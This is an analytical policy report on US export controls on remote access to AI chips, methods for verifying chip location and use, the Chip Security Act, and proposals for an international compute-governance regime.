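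The server builder asks the questions and applies for the licence, but the tenant has to tell the operator who its owners are. The licence requirement covers all 500 chips, including the 200 meant for the banks, because it depends on what the data centre as a whole provides to Chinese companies. One large Chinese tenant can therefore delay deliveries for an operator's other tenants. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider keeping Chinese customers' computing separate.

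Now suppose the operator orders no new chips and instead rents the Chinese tenant 300 that a bank has given up. The chips stay where they are, but BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Malaysia. The operator itself then has to apply to BIS, an American agency, for a license, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

| Situation | Who acts | What it must do |
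|---|---|---|
| New chips arrive; tenant stays at 600 | Server builder | Obtain the customer checks; get a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia |
| New chips arrive; tenant grows to 900 | Server builder | The same, and get permission for the data-centre use as well |
| No new chips; tenant grows to 900 | Operator | Get a licence before the change |
| Tenant already had 900 on 19 November | Operator | Get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue |
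| An American company owns the data centre; new chips arrive; tenant stays at 600 | Server builder | Obtain the customer checks; report the shipment to BIS; warn the owner in writing about later changes of use |

In the last row, the owner needs no licence for Malaysia because it is headquartered in the United States, but it must file a report by the first business day of the following month. If the Chinese tenant grew to 900 chips, the American owner would need a licence like any other owner, since WilmerHale find no exemption from the data-centre control for American operators.

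### Five countries and the Emirates

The separate requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of how the buyer plans to use the chips. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, officials will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. They will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from those countries.

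This gives the five governments reasons to help American inspectors. Malaysia, for example, may get faster licences for its data centres if it helps, and may put its other exports at risk, including goods unrelated to AI, if it doesn't. BIS can also add more countries to the list.

Chips for the United Arab Emirates already needed a licence. According to Holland & Knight, a separate provision in the new rule lets chips go there without one if every party to the deal is on a list that the United States has approved in advance. Because that exemption is limited to particular companies, officials can look at a buyer's own record. The exemption for the other five countries is open to any company based in the United States.

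The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design their own chips and have foreign factories make them. This restriction affects some friendly countries, because designers based outside a list of allies and Taiwan can no longer qualify as "authorized". Holland & Knight note that Israel isn't on the list. An Israeli designer that BIS has not individually approved faces immediate disruption.

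### Who wrote the rule, and did BIS have the power?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule with a disclaimer that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS", a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). WilmerHale takes the disclaimer as a sign of disagreement within the government, which fits reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent prevailed over Commerce Secretary Lutnick.

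The authorship matters because BIS still has to run the system. Review is case by case, so a reluctant agency could approve most applications and let Chinese companies keep renting much as before. The H200 allowances for ByteDance and Tencent, mostly for use outside mainland China, are each more than 130 times the new limit, so large approvals are possible.

BIS has a fairly strong legal case for restricting new shipments, since it has restricted goods by their intended use before, as in the 2022 control on Chinese supercomputers. Treating a new tenant as a "transfer" of the chips goes further. According to WilmerHale, BIS appears to be claiming power over a service that foreign companies provide abroad, when its authority under the Export Control Reform Act concerns goods, software and technology. BIS can reasonably answer that it is still controlling the chips, but that answer is less convincing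 because BIS spent years telling cloud companies that the regulations didn't cover their service, and then asked Congress for a law that would.

The 90-day deadline has less legal support. If a data centre bought its chips lawfully in 2024 and has rented them to the same Chinese company ever since, nobody has exported or transferred anything new. WilmerHale write that BIS does not say which prohibition such an operator would be breaking. The stated consequence of missing the deadline is that the operator may "face future export restrictions". An operator that plans to expand will take that seriously even if the legal basis is weak, but one that already has all the chips it wants may not.

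BIS also says that much of this renting was already illegal. The October 2023 rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now reads those words to include a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. This older control has no minimum size, so on BIS's reading it could cover a data centre with 100 H100s if a Chinese company used 60 of them, even though the whole data centre is less than a seventh of the new limit. BIS advises companies to report themselves if they broke the requirement.

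Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deals contestable, and the National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned renting. The claims have some basis, since BIS's old opinions concerned the company that rents out computing, while the 2023 rule concerned the company that ships the chips. BIS could therefore have required a licence to ship the chips without restricting the rental. But few sellers could have guessed this from the published text. If BIS tried to punish one for a 2024 sale, the seller could reply that the agency's own opinions had suggested the arrangement was lawful.

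### How governments and companies have responded

Beijing threatened countermeasures, and Singapore still offers to share information but not to enforce American controls. Malaysia had begun to act on its own shortly before the rule came out. Its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures could help both Malaysia and BIS spot discrepancies, such as an operator that declares 5,000 chips but uses only enough electricity for 2,000.

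The industry has a lot of money at stake, including the $4.2 billion that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary had prepaid. An operator that built its data centre around such a customer must now hope for a licence or find other tenants. Katten advise banks that lend to data centres to check the tenants too, and to write the rule into their loan agreements, since a borrower that loses its largest customer may be unable to repay. If lenders follow this advice, some operators' banks will ask about Chinese tenants before BIS does.

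Companies have until 19 January 2027 to send BIS comments on the rule, which stays in force in the meantime. Morrison Foerster thinks they should press hardest on the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked sites.

### Would the same checks catch dangerous training?

A data centre operator that knows its customers could, in principle, notice someone training a dangerous model. The November rule requires operators to collect much of the information they would need. They must find out who owns their tenants and how much computing each Chinese company uses, and some must know whether a tenant is training models for someone else. The exemption for recommender systems also requires someone to establish what the chips are used for, though BIS may have to rely on what the tenant declares.

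But the checks are based on where a tenant comes from, and the danger does not depend on that. A Chinese company can trigger the rule by renting 900 H100s for a single day, while a company with no Chinese ties could rent 100,000 H100s for five months, enough to train Grok 4, and the checks would establish only who owned the company. The company would not have to disclose what it was training or whether it had tested the result.

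The limit also measures speed, but the size of a training run depends on both speed and time. An operator could easily calculate how large a run each tenant could do, since it knows how many chips the tenant has reserved and for how long. At the usual efficiency, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days perform about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the amount at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. A safety rule could require operators to report any tenant, whatever its nationality, whose bookings allowed more than a set number of operations. The reports would show that a large run was possible, but not whether the tenant had used the chips for training or for serving customers, let alone whether the model was dangerous.

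Earlier rules did not include a general safety check either. The H200 terms in the Federal Register (2026) require Chinese recipients to screen remote users, but this screening also checks identity. BIS now reviews data centre licences one at a time, so it could add questions about testing. However, only data centres with Chinese customers would have to answer them, which would be an odd limit for a safety measure.

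The November rule's largest omission is data centres in the United States. The National Law Review points out that the rule covers only foreign data centres, because a chip installed in Texas has not left the country. A Chinese company can therefore still rent computing in Texas without breaching it. BIS had partly addressed such cases in January 2025. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* reports that BIS warned American cloud companies to be alert when they trained an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then handed over the weights. The warning accompanied the control on model weights, which BIS removed in November. Even before then, the warning did not cover an American start-up training the same model.

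## Can a chip's location and use be verified?

Recent AI chips already have the features needed to check roughly which country they are in, and running the checks would probably cost a few million dollars a year. Verifying what a chip is doing is much harder, and most of the hardware that could prove this to a distrustful foreign government has been proposed but not built. Two rivals could use these tools to verify a safety agreement, but one could also use them to enforce an embargo on the other, so a buyer who expects an embargo has good reason to refuse them.

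Two papers from 2026 sort the methods by readiness. Avellar and Grunewald cover ten that a government could introduce within about a year. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable today to speculative. The main options are:

| Method | Readiness | What it shows | Who must cooperate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping documents | In use | Where the paperwork places the chip | Exporters and resellers | Low |
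| Visits | In use | Which chips are in a building that day | Data centre and host government | High, because inspectors must travel |
| Recall of random chips | New, but needs no new technology | That the chips are probably still in the country | Owners and American embassies | Storage and trained staff |
| Signal delay | About a year away | That a working chip is near a reference server | Chipmaker and owner | Up to about $12.5 million a year |
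| Meters and off-switches in the chip | Years away | How much computing a chip has done, or that it has a licence | Chipmaker, foundry and buyer | Unknown |

### Documents, visits and recalled chips

The simplest method is to pick exported chips at random and trace each one through contracts, shipping records and the receiving data centre's inventory. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low, because smugglers can forge documents and auditors often can't get a foreign reseller's records. The method can at least show whether American companies are selling directly to forbidden customers.

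Visits work much better, but each one requires inspectors' time and, abroad, the host government's consent. Video takes less effort, since an auditor can watch through fixed cameras or direct an employee who carries a camera through the server room. AI can now generate a fake feed in real time, so the auditor should ask for things nobody could have prepared, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

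Verifying the location of every declared chip does not show whether there are undeclared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, once relied heavily on checking individual facilities. Avellar and Grunewald write that this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Another proposal is to bring the chip to the inspector. BIS would choose serial numbers at random, and each owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip from China first. If an operator had secretly resold 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, 30 random requests would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9³⁰). If it had resold only 100, the chance would be 26 percent.

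The burden on honest owners would be modest. A study at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45 percent of its Nvidia chips needed replacing each year, so a site with 10,000 chips would already remove about 45 a year. But BIS would first need a registry of chips and their owners, and embassy staff would have to learn to spot a serial number moved from one chip to another.

### Timing a reply

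An advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key, which it can use to sign a message and so prove which chip it is. In a delay-based check, a reference server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance in km = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

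If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 km. That area includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so the result doesn't identify the country. But it rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The limit has to be tighter near a border. For a data centre 100 km from China with a reference server beside it, the reply would have to arrive in less than a millisecond to show that the chip isn't in China.

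Real connections take detours and pass through equipment that adds delay, so the proven distance is usually much larger than the true one. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The formula gives a reply time of about a third of a millisecond for that distance.

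A quick reply proves that the chip is near the server that contacted it, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply proves very little, since anyone can add delay. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore could be in Shenzhen, or it could be across the street from the server on a bad connection. A slow reply is a reason to ask questions or send an inspector, but it isn't evidence of smuggling.

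Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler with private high-speed fibre could make a chip look closer than it is. This would defeat a check that assumes ordinary internet delays, but not one based on the physical limit on signal speed. That limit is somewhat looser than the one in the formula, because radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious inspector would therefore treat a 5-millisecond reply as proof that the chip is within 750 km, which still excludes Shenzhen.

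The check also depends on the security of the keys and reference servers, since someone who stole a chip's key or took over a server could fake a passing result. It can't find a chip that is disconnected, such as one in a shipping container or warehouse. It also can't reveal whether a customer in Shanghai is remotely using a chip that has never left Malaysia.

The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the reference servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari, citing the same original study, gives a total of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. Even $12.5 million is only about half a percent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro indictment.

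### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a service that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Its location checks, which were optional at first, use simple delay measurements and security features already in Nvidia's chips, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified publicly in the Senate three days later. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify which chips these companies have, and where, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers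 after delivery.

The service covers more than 100,000 chips, less than 2 percent of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how audits will check location. The tool can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For an H100 or H200, Nvidia presumably has to rely more on what the customer's server reports.

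The customer installs the tracking program, so a smuggler could leave it off the servers they plan to divert. Nvidia would notice only if it compared the number of chips reporting through the program with the number it has sold. That comparison would be useful, since a similar gap raised the suspicions about Megaspeed.

Honest customers may accept the software to get a licence. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia complains that the new export rules burden properly vetted customers. But he says his company will adopt the tool if that helps get orders approved.

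### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require something similar of every company that exports advanced AI chips. The U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced in May, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips themselves.

The bill then became more flexible. By July the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several acceptable "chip security mechanisms", including delay-based checking, periodic audits, and certificates from American companies that all the chips under their control were accounted for. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), this version doesn't force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off-switch, and the commerce secretary can waive some requirements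 that might harm American competitiveness.

The March text gives the department a year to act and requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable". In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections when they should be random or at very short notice. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound because an operator who knows the inspection date can prepare. The text also seems to leave out chips already installed abroad until someone moves or resells them.

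The bill's effect therefore depends largely on which methods the Commerce Department chooses. The department could satisfy the March text with audits and certificates, but Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants every exported chip tagged so that officials can tell which country it is in. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

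The chip industry's trade association, SIA, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says the company's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account.

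It is hard to call verification infeasible now that Nvidia is imposing its own tool on customers and researchers have made a rudimentary version work on H100s. But it remains untested on millions of chips whose owners might want to cheat.

Nvidia has also argued that there is little smuggling to stop. In October it said the diversion uncovered by authorities and journalists was insignificant, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That claim covers only known cases, and even those are large if the allegations are true. Infobae also reports that CSET found signal checks to be the cheapest of the bill's main options.

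In early December congressional leaders agreed to include the bill, along with the MATCH Act, in the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for tracking a chip's location or monitoring inventory. If the package keeps the one-year deadline and becomes law at the end of December, the Commerce Department will have until the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

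### What is the chip doing?

Cloud companies already record each customer's chip-hours, power and network traffic for billing, and an auditor can use those records to check how much computing the customer received. The records don't cover a company that runs its own data centre, and a customer can split its work among several providers. One analysis that Ansari cites found that a developer could in theory disguise the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

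Software can also infer what kind of job a chip is running from its pattern of power and memory use, though not always correctly. In one test, such a classifier identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Suppose it is wrong 5 percent of the time about every kind of job, and 20 of a provider's 1,000 jobs are training runs. It would find 19 of them but also flag 49 other jobs, so most of its alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested how well it works on customers who are trying to fool it.

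Outsiders can detect a large computing site from its electricity use without the operator's help, but they can't tell from that alone whether the site is training AI or running a climate simulation.

The more ambitious proposals rely on evidence from the chip itself. A "trusted execution environment" is a protected area where code runs and that even the machine's owner cannot access. A developer could use one to prove that it ran a certain safety test, or that training stayed under a limit, without revealing the model's weights. Nvidia's H100 has such an area. But Ansari reported in April 2026 that the systems then available could not cover several chips working together, which rules out using them for frontier training.

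Chips could also measure their own work. The H100 already counts its operations, but its designers meant the counters for finding faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. A stronger design by an engineer named Petrie spreads about 10,000 security circuits across the chip. Each holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out, unless it receives a new licence. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or half a percent. Ansari doubts that circuits this small leave enough room for protection against a skilled attacker.

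Even a perfect meter would measure only the amount of computing. Adapting an existing model for a new purpose usually takes less than 1 percent of the computing originally used to train it, so a developer could make a model much more dangerous without coming near the limit.

### The H20 and the fear of a backdoor

In 2025, American legislators proposed the Chip Security Act, and Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors, or hidden ways for an outsider to enter or control a device, in its H20 chip. Briefly notes that Nvidia has denied that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

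Nvidia's denial is consistent with its later tracking software, because a chip can sign a reply when its owner connects it without giving anyone control over it. 3DTested's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that Nvidia publishes the code of the program customers install, and that the program can't switch off a smuggled chip.

But the customer can read only that program. Nvidia also writes and signs the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, and a Chinese buyer can't easily confirm what it does or what the next update will add. Such a buyer has reason to worry, because Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor. Each processor would have to check its licence before going online, so the US government could disable a chip in Shanghai by refusing to renew its licence.

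Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model above a certain size without telling the other. Each would want to know where the other's large clusters were and how much computing they had done. Location checks and meters could provide that information, but they would also give Washington a list of the Nvidia chips in China that it never licensed. Owners of smuggled chips, who must hide them from export inspectors, would have to declare them to safety inspectors, and would do so only if they trusted the two groups not to share records.

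Such an agreement would have to apply to both sides, which an export law doesn't do. The Chip Security Act covers chips sent abroad, so it would not put a mechanism on chips that stay in the United States. An American law also can't put meters in Huawei's chips. China would have to install those itself, and it has less reason to agree if it first encounters such features as a tool of the embargo.

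Location checks without an off-switch are easier to accept, and they would be enough to find smuggled chips. An off-switch would help when a stolen chip can be located but not retrieved. However, an American power to shut down other countries' data centres would alarm many buyers besides the smugglers it was aimed at. Similarly, the IAEA can inspect a nuclear plant with the host country's consent but cannot switch it off.

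### Hardware that both sides can inspect

Some researchers want to build the checks into hardware that neither side has to take on trust. In a proposal called FlexHEG, a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case and monitors everything that goes in or out. It could count operations or confirm that a developer followed an agreed rule. If someone opened the case, the processor would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

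The proposal recommends open designs such as OpenTitan, which Chinese and American engineers could both check for hidden functions. But a published design doesn't prove that the finished chip matches it. Ansari considers tampering at the design, packaging or foundry stage the most serious threat from a hostile state, because it could affect a whole production run at once. Inspectors could cut open a random sample of chips and compare them with the design, though researchers who study AI audits don't think inspections at that level are feasible yet.

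Nobody has published a measurement of how much FlexHEG's second processor would slow the AI chip down. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version would work, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years.

The researcher Shavit has proposed a different approach, which needs less trust in the chips that do the training. The developer would save snapshots of the model during training, and inspectors would later repeat short stretches of the work on a separate cluster that both governments trust, to check that the record is accurate. The two sides would still have to build or choose that cluster, but inspecting one small cluster together is easier than inspecting every data centre in two countries. Nobody has yet developed a version of the method that is both efficient and provably secure.

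Governments could also share control of the licences, so that none could shut down a chip alone. If a majority had to approve each licence, China would worry that American allies could form that majority. If all had to approve, any one government could stop everyone's training by refusing to sign. Ansari found no prototype of such a system and no settled answer to what should happen when a government doesn't respond.

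These designs don't have to defeat every attack. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably alter a single chip, but altering thousands would be impractical. Ansari therefore argues for hardware that reveals tampering rather than hardware that nobody can break, much as nuclear inspectors use seals. An inspector who found a broken seal would know that something was wrong even if the meter's reading was lost.

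Time may be the larger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters and licences, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If they started in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may be making many more chips of its own, and the most powerful models may need fewer chips than they do now.

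## What would an international regime built for safety look like?

Even perfect hardware for checking chips would not settle who may have the chips, who does the checking, or what happens to a country that cheats. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them, and technical means of verification and enforcement, which include export controls. The United States already has export controls but no international safety rules to enforce with them.

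In November 2026 the head of the United Nations urged countries to set up AI safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Researchers have already worked out several designs, but no government has adopted any.

### Three designs

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts with national rules for AI developers. A developer would have to notify its government before a training run above about 10²⁶ operations, and later submit a risk assessment or even wait for approval. It would also have to protect its model weights and let outsiders test the model before release. An International AI Agency would turn these rules into common standards and check that countries applied them.

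Members of Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would press countries to comply by refusing to sell large quantities of the best chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. They could resume sales once the country complied. Belfield thinks a registry to track the chips could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that could stop everyone from training models with more than a set amount of computation. It gives 10²⁵ operations as an example of a first threshold, which experts would revise regularly as algorithms improved. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's V3 took about a third of that threshold and training xAI's Grok 4 took 50 times the threshold. A pause at that level would forbid American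 companies to train models of a size they already sell.

Under this plan, governments would limit how many AI chips each manufacturer could make, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs. They would also limit how many chips each buyer could import. The chips would have built-in meters and off-switches.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) is more concerned with countries with hardly any AI chips. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a study that found public cloud centres with GPUs in only 30 countries. Gomes proposes letting manufacturers sell chips more widely if the chips contain a tamper-resistant monitoring module. The module would keep a signed record of large training runs and report regularly to an authority. It would also tie the most capable models to registered installations to prevent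 unauthorised copying. The initial rules would not limit what anyone could train.

| | Secure Chips Agreement | Compute Pause Button | Safety-conditioned exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who are the members? | The US and allies that make chips or chipmaking equipment, then other compliant countries; probably not China | Ideally all countries, under a treaty or an agreement among chip producers | Ideally all countries, with a role for regional bodies such as the African Union |
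| What is the bargain? | Chips in return for national rules on frontier AI | Everyone gives up the largest training runs and keeps access to safer uses | Wider sales and access in return for monitoring |
| What must a buyer do to get chips? | Be in a country that meets the agency's standards | Get a licence based on the chip, buyer, use and quantity, within a quota | Accept chips with a certified monitoring module |
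| Who inspects? | The International AI Agency, remotely at first and later on site | An international body and national regulators | A multilateral body and regional authorities, mostly through automatic records |
| What happens to violators? | No new chips until the country complies | Chips lose their licences or shut down; fines and trade sanctions | Orders to fix the problem, then suspension, then loss of chips and shared computing |
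| Are American laboratories bound? | Yes, through American law | Yes, by the same limit as everyone else | Yes, if chips sold at home carry the module too |

Each design would treat the careful laboratory in Shanghai from the earlier example differently. Under Belfield's agreement, the agency would judge countries, so the laboratory's good conduct would not get it many chips unless the agency also approved of China's rules. Under the Pause Button, it could train up to the same limit as the careless developer in Texas. Under Gomes' scheme, both could buy monitored chips.

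Belfield and Gomes would also require safety tests before a model's release. Al Ramiah and colleagues base their limit on size because tests can miss dangers that nobody has foreseen. That worry is reasonable, but a limit based only on size treats careful and careless developers the same.

### How well does the nuclear comparison fit?

All three designs borrow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which 191 states have joined. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let IAEA inspectors into their nuclear sites. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Members may export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards, and Belfield's agreement copies that condition.

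The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates export controls among countries that supply nuclear technology. Governments formed it after India used a reactor supplied by Canada to make plutonium for a nuclear test in 1974. The members agree on what to restrict, and each government licenses exports from its own country.

A group of chip suppliers could be even smaller. Belfield cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the nuclear group's list, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. The chip companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so those five governments could control most of the supply. Chips are also physical goods, and a frontier data centre, like a large enrichment plant, is hard to hide.

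The nuclear comparison is much weaker for telling peaceful uses from dangerous ones. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while a bomb typically needs about 90 percent, so an inspector can learn a lot from a sample. An H100 looks the same whether it is used to tutor schoolchildren or to help someone design a pathogen. There are also far more chips to watch. The world has a little over 400 power reactors, while Nvidia alone makes millions of AI chips a year.

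Belfield would limit the regime to the most advanced AI chips, which he estimates make up about one in 400,000 chips. That would exclude the chips in phones and cars, but hospitals, banks and online shops also use the chips that frontier laboratories buy.

Chips go out of date quickly, while enriched uranium stays usable for decades. Belfield sees this as an advantage for the regime, because a country can't stockpile enough chips to stay competitive for long and has to keep buying new ones. That is true of a country that wants to stay at the frontier, but one cut off by suppliers might only want a model as dangerous as today's best. As algorithms improved, it could train such a model with fewer and fewer of its old chips.

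Unlike uranium enrichment, AI development can be done over the internet, so a developer in a country that the regime had refused could rent chips in a country it had approved. Members would therefore have to check who their data centres' customers were. Renting could also help the regime, since suppliers can cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

Copying is a bigger problem because a thief who steals a model, unlike one who steals a bomb, can give it to everyone. Belfield compares a trained model to reactor fuel, which licensed operators in each country could receive under supervision. But one unsupervised copy would defeat the arrangement. Gomes thinks open-weight models are more like encryption software, which the US government tried and failed to keep from spreading abroad in the 1990s. A chip regime is therefore most effective before a model is trained, and much less effective once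 its weights are public.

Nuclear inspection also took a long time to develop. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 but agreed on a model for its inspections only in the early 1970s. An AI agency founded in 2027 that moved at the same pace would reach that point around 2040.

### Punishing a country that cheats

Suppose inspectors discover that a member country with 50,000 H100s has secretly trained a frontier model. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, other members would stop selling it new chips, but its existing chips would keep working. At the efficiency assumed earlier, those chips could train another model on the scale of Grok 4 in about ten months.

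Al Ramiah and colleagues would respond to a breach by cancelling the chips' operating licences, which would stop the chips from working. Gomes would start more gently, with closer monitoring and an order to correct the breach, and then suspend the country's certification. If the breaches continued, other governments could jointly cut off the country's supplies. Several governments would have to approve any remote restriction on chips.

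Disabling chips a country already has would be a much stronger penalty than refusing to supply new ones. But Ansari notes that the international proposals depend on metering and enforcement hardware that does not yet exist in a reliable enough form. For now, refusing new chips is the only one of these penalties governments could rely on.

Refusal has a mixed record in the nuclear case. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge this failure but note that IAEA inspectors uncovered undeclared nuclear work in Iran and that most countries have kept to the treaty.

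The IAEA's board reports serious breaches to the UN Security Council, and Gomes proposes a similar referral for AI. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto action by the Council, so under this system it could punish Malaysia or Brazil but not either of them.

### Would China and the United States join?

China has little reason to join a regime that would keep it permanently behind. Belfield replies that his agreement would at least let China earn access to chips, which the 2024 controls did not. But he expects the International AI Agency to consist of American allies, because of rivalry, fear of espionage and Chinese objections to the controls, so China would have to let its rival's allies judge its laboratories. He also proposes a joint American and allied project to train frontier models, which might eventually get first claim on the best chips, or even all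 of them. China would then stay behind even if it passed every inspection.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also divided the world into countries that could have nuclear weapons and countries that could not, and most governments accepted it. But China joined only in 1992, as one of the five recognised nuclear powers. Beijing might similarly accept a chip regime only if it had equal standing with the United States, rather than being a buyer whose access depended on its conduct.

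China has also begun to build an alternative. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization started in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. Governments that resent American controls could prefer this organization to a group of American allies.

Some American companies would be willing to include China. In May 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed an American-led body modelled on the IAEA, with China as a possible member, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. The body could grow out of links between national testing institutes. David Sacks expected talks with China to achieve only limited results but thought the two countries might agree on cybersecurity standards, since neither wants rogue actors to misuse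 AI.

The Pause Button would put the same limit on the United States and China. This makes it easier to defend in Beijing but harder to defend in Washington, because Chinese companies could then catch up.

The United States has so far put few binding limits on its own developers. When Belfield wrote, an executive order required them to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The accord that the White House signed with leading technology companies in September 2026 does not require this either. The Commerce Department's testing centre has $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. The United States would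 probably fail the test that Belfield wants other countries to pass.

Gomes argues that companies could still come to support an international standard, because they would rather follow one set of rules than many conflicting ones. Legislators in 42 American states introduced AI bills in 2025, though few became law. But this reasoning mainly supports uniform rules, which Congress could provide without admitting foreign inspectors.

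In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared exposing its trade secrets. But the Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors into American chemical plants, and BIS helps manage the visits. American industry can evidently accept inspections under a treaty that also applies to its foreign competitors.

### A club without China

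A club of American allies would be easier to start. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. This group could later adopt safety rules for its members, but its reported purpose is to guard against China.

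*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty under which requests to export AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members would face a presumption of denial. BIS applies the same policy to many Chinese buyers. A council could also limit how many AI chips members made each year.

The club would leave out China, the main rival, but Belfield argues that it could still stop other countries from becoming "compute havens", whose lax rules would attract developers as tax havens attract money. His version would also bind American laboratories, which build the most capable models. Binding them might do more for safety than anything the club did to China, though members could still slow down only as far as their lead allowed.

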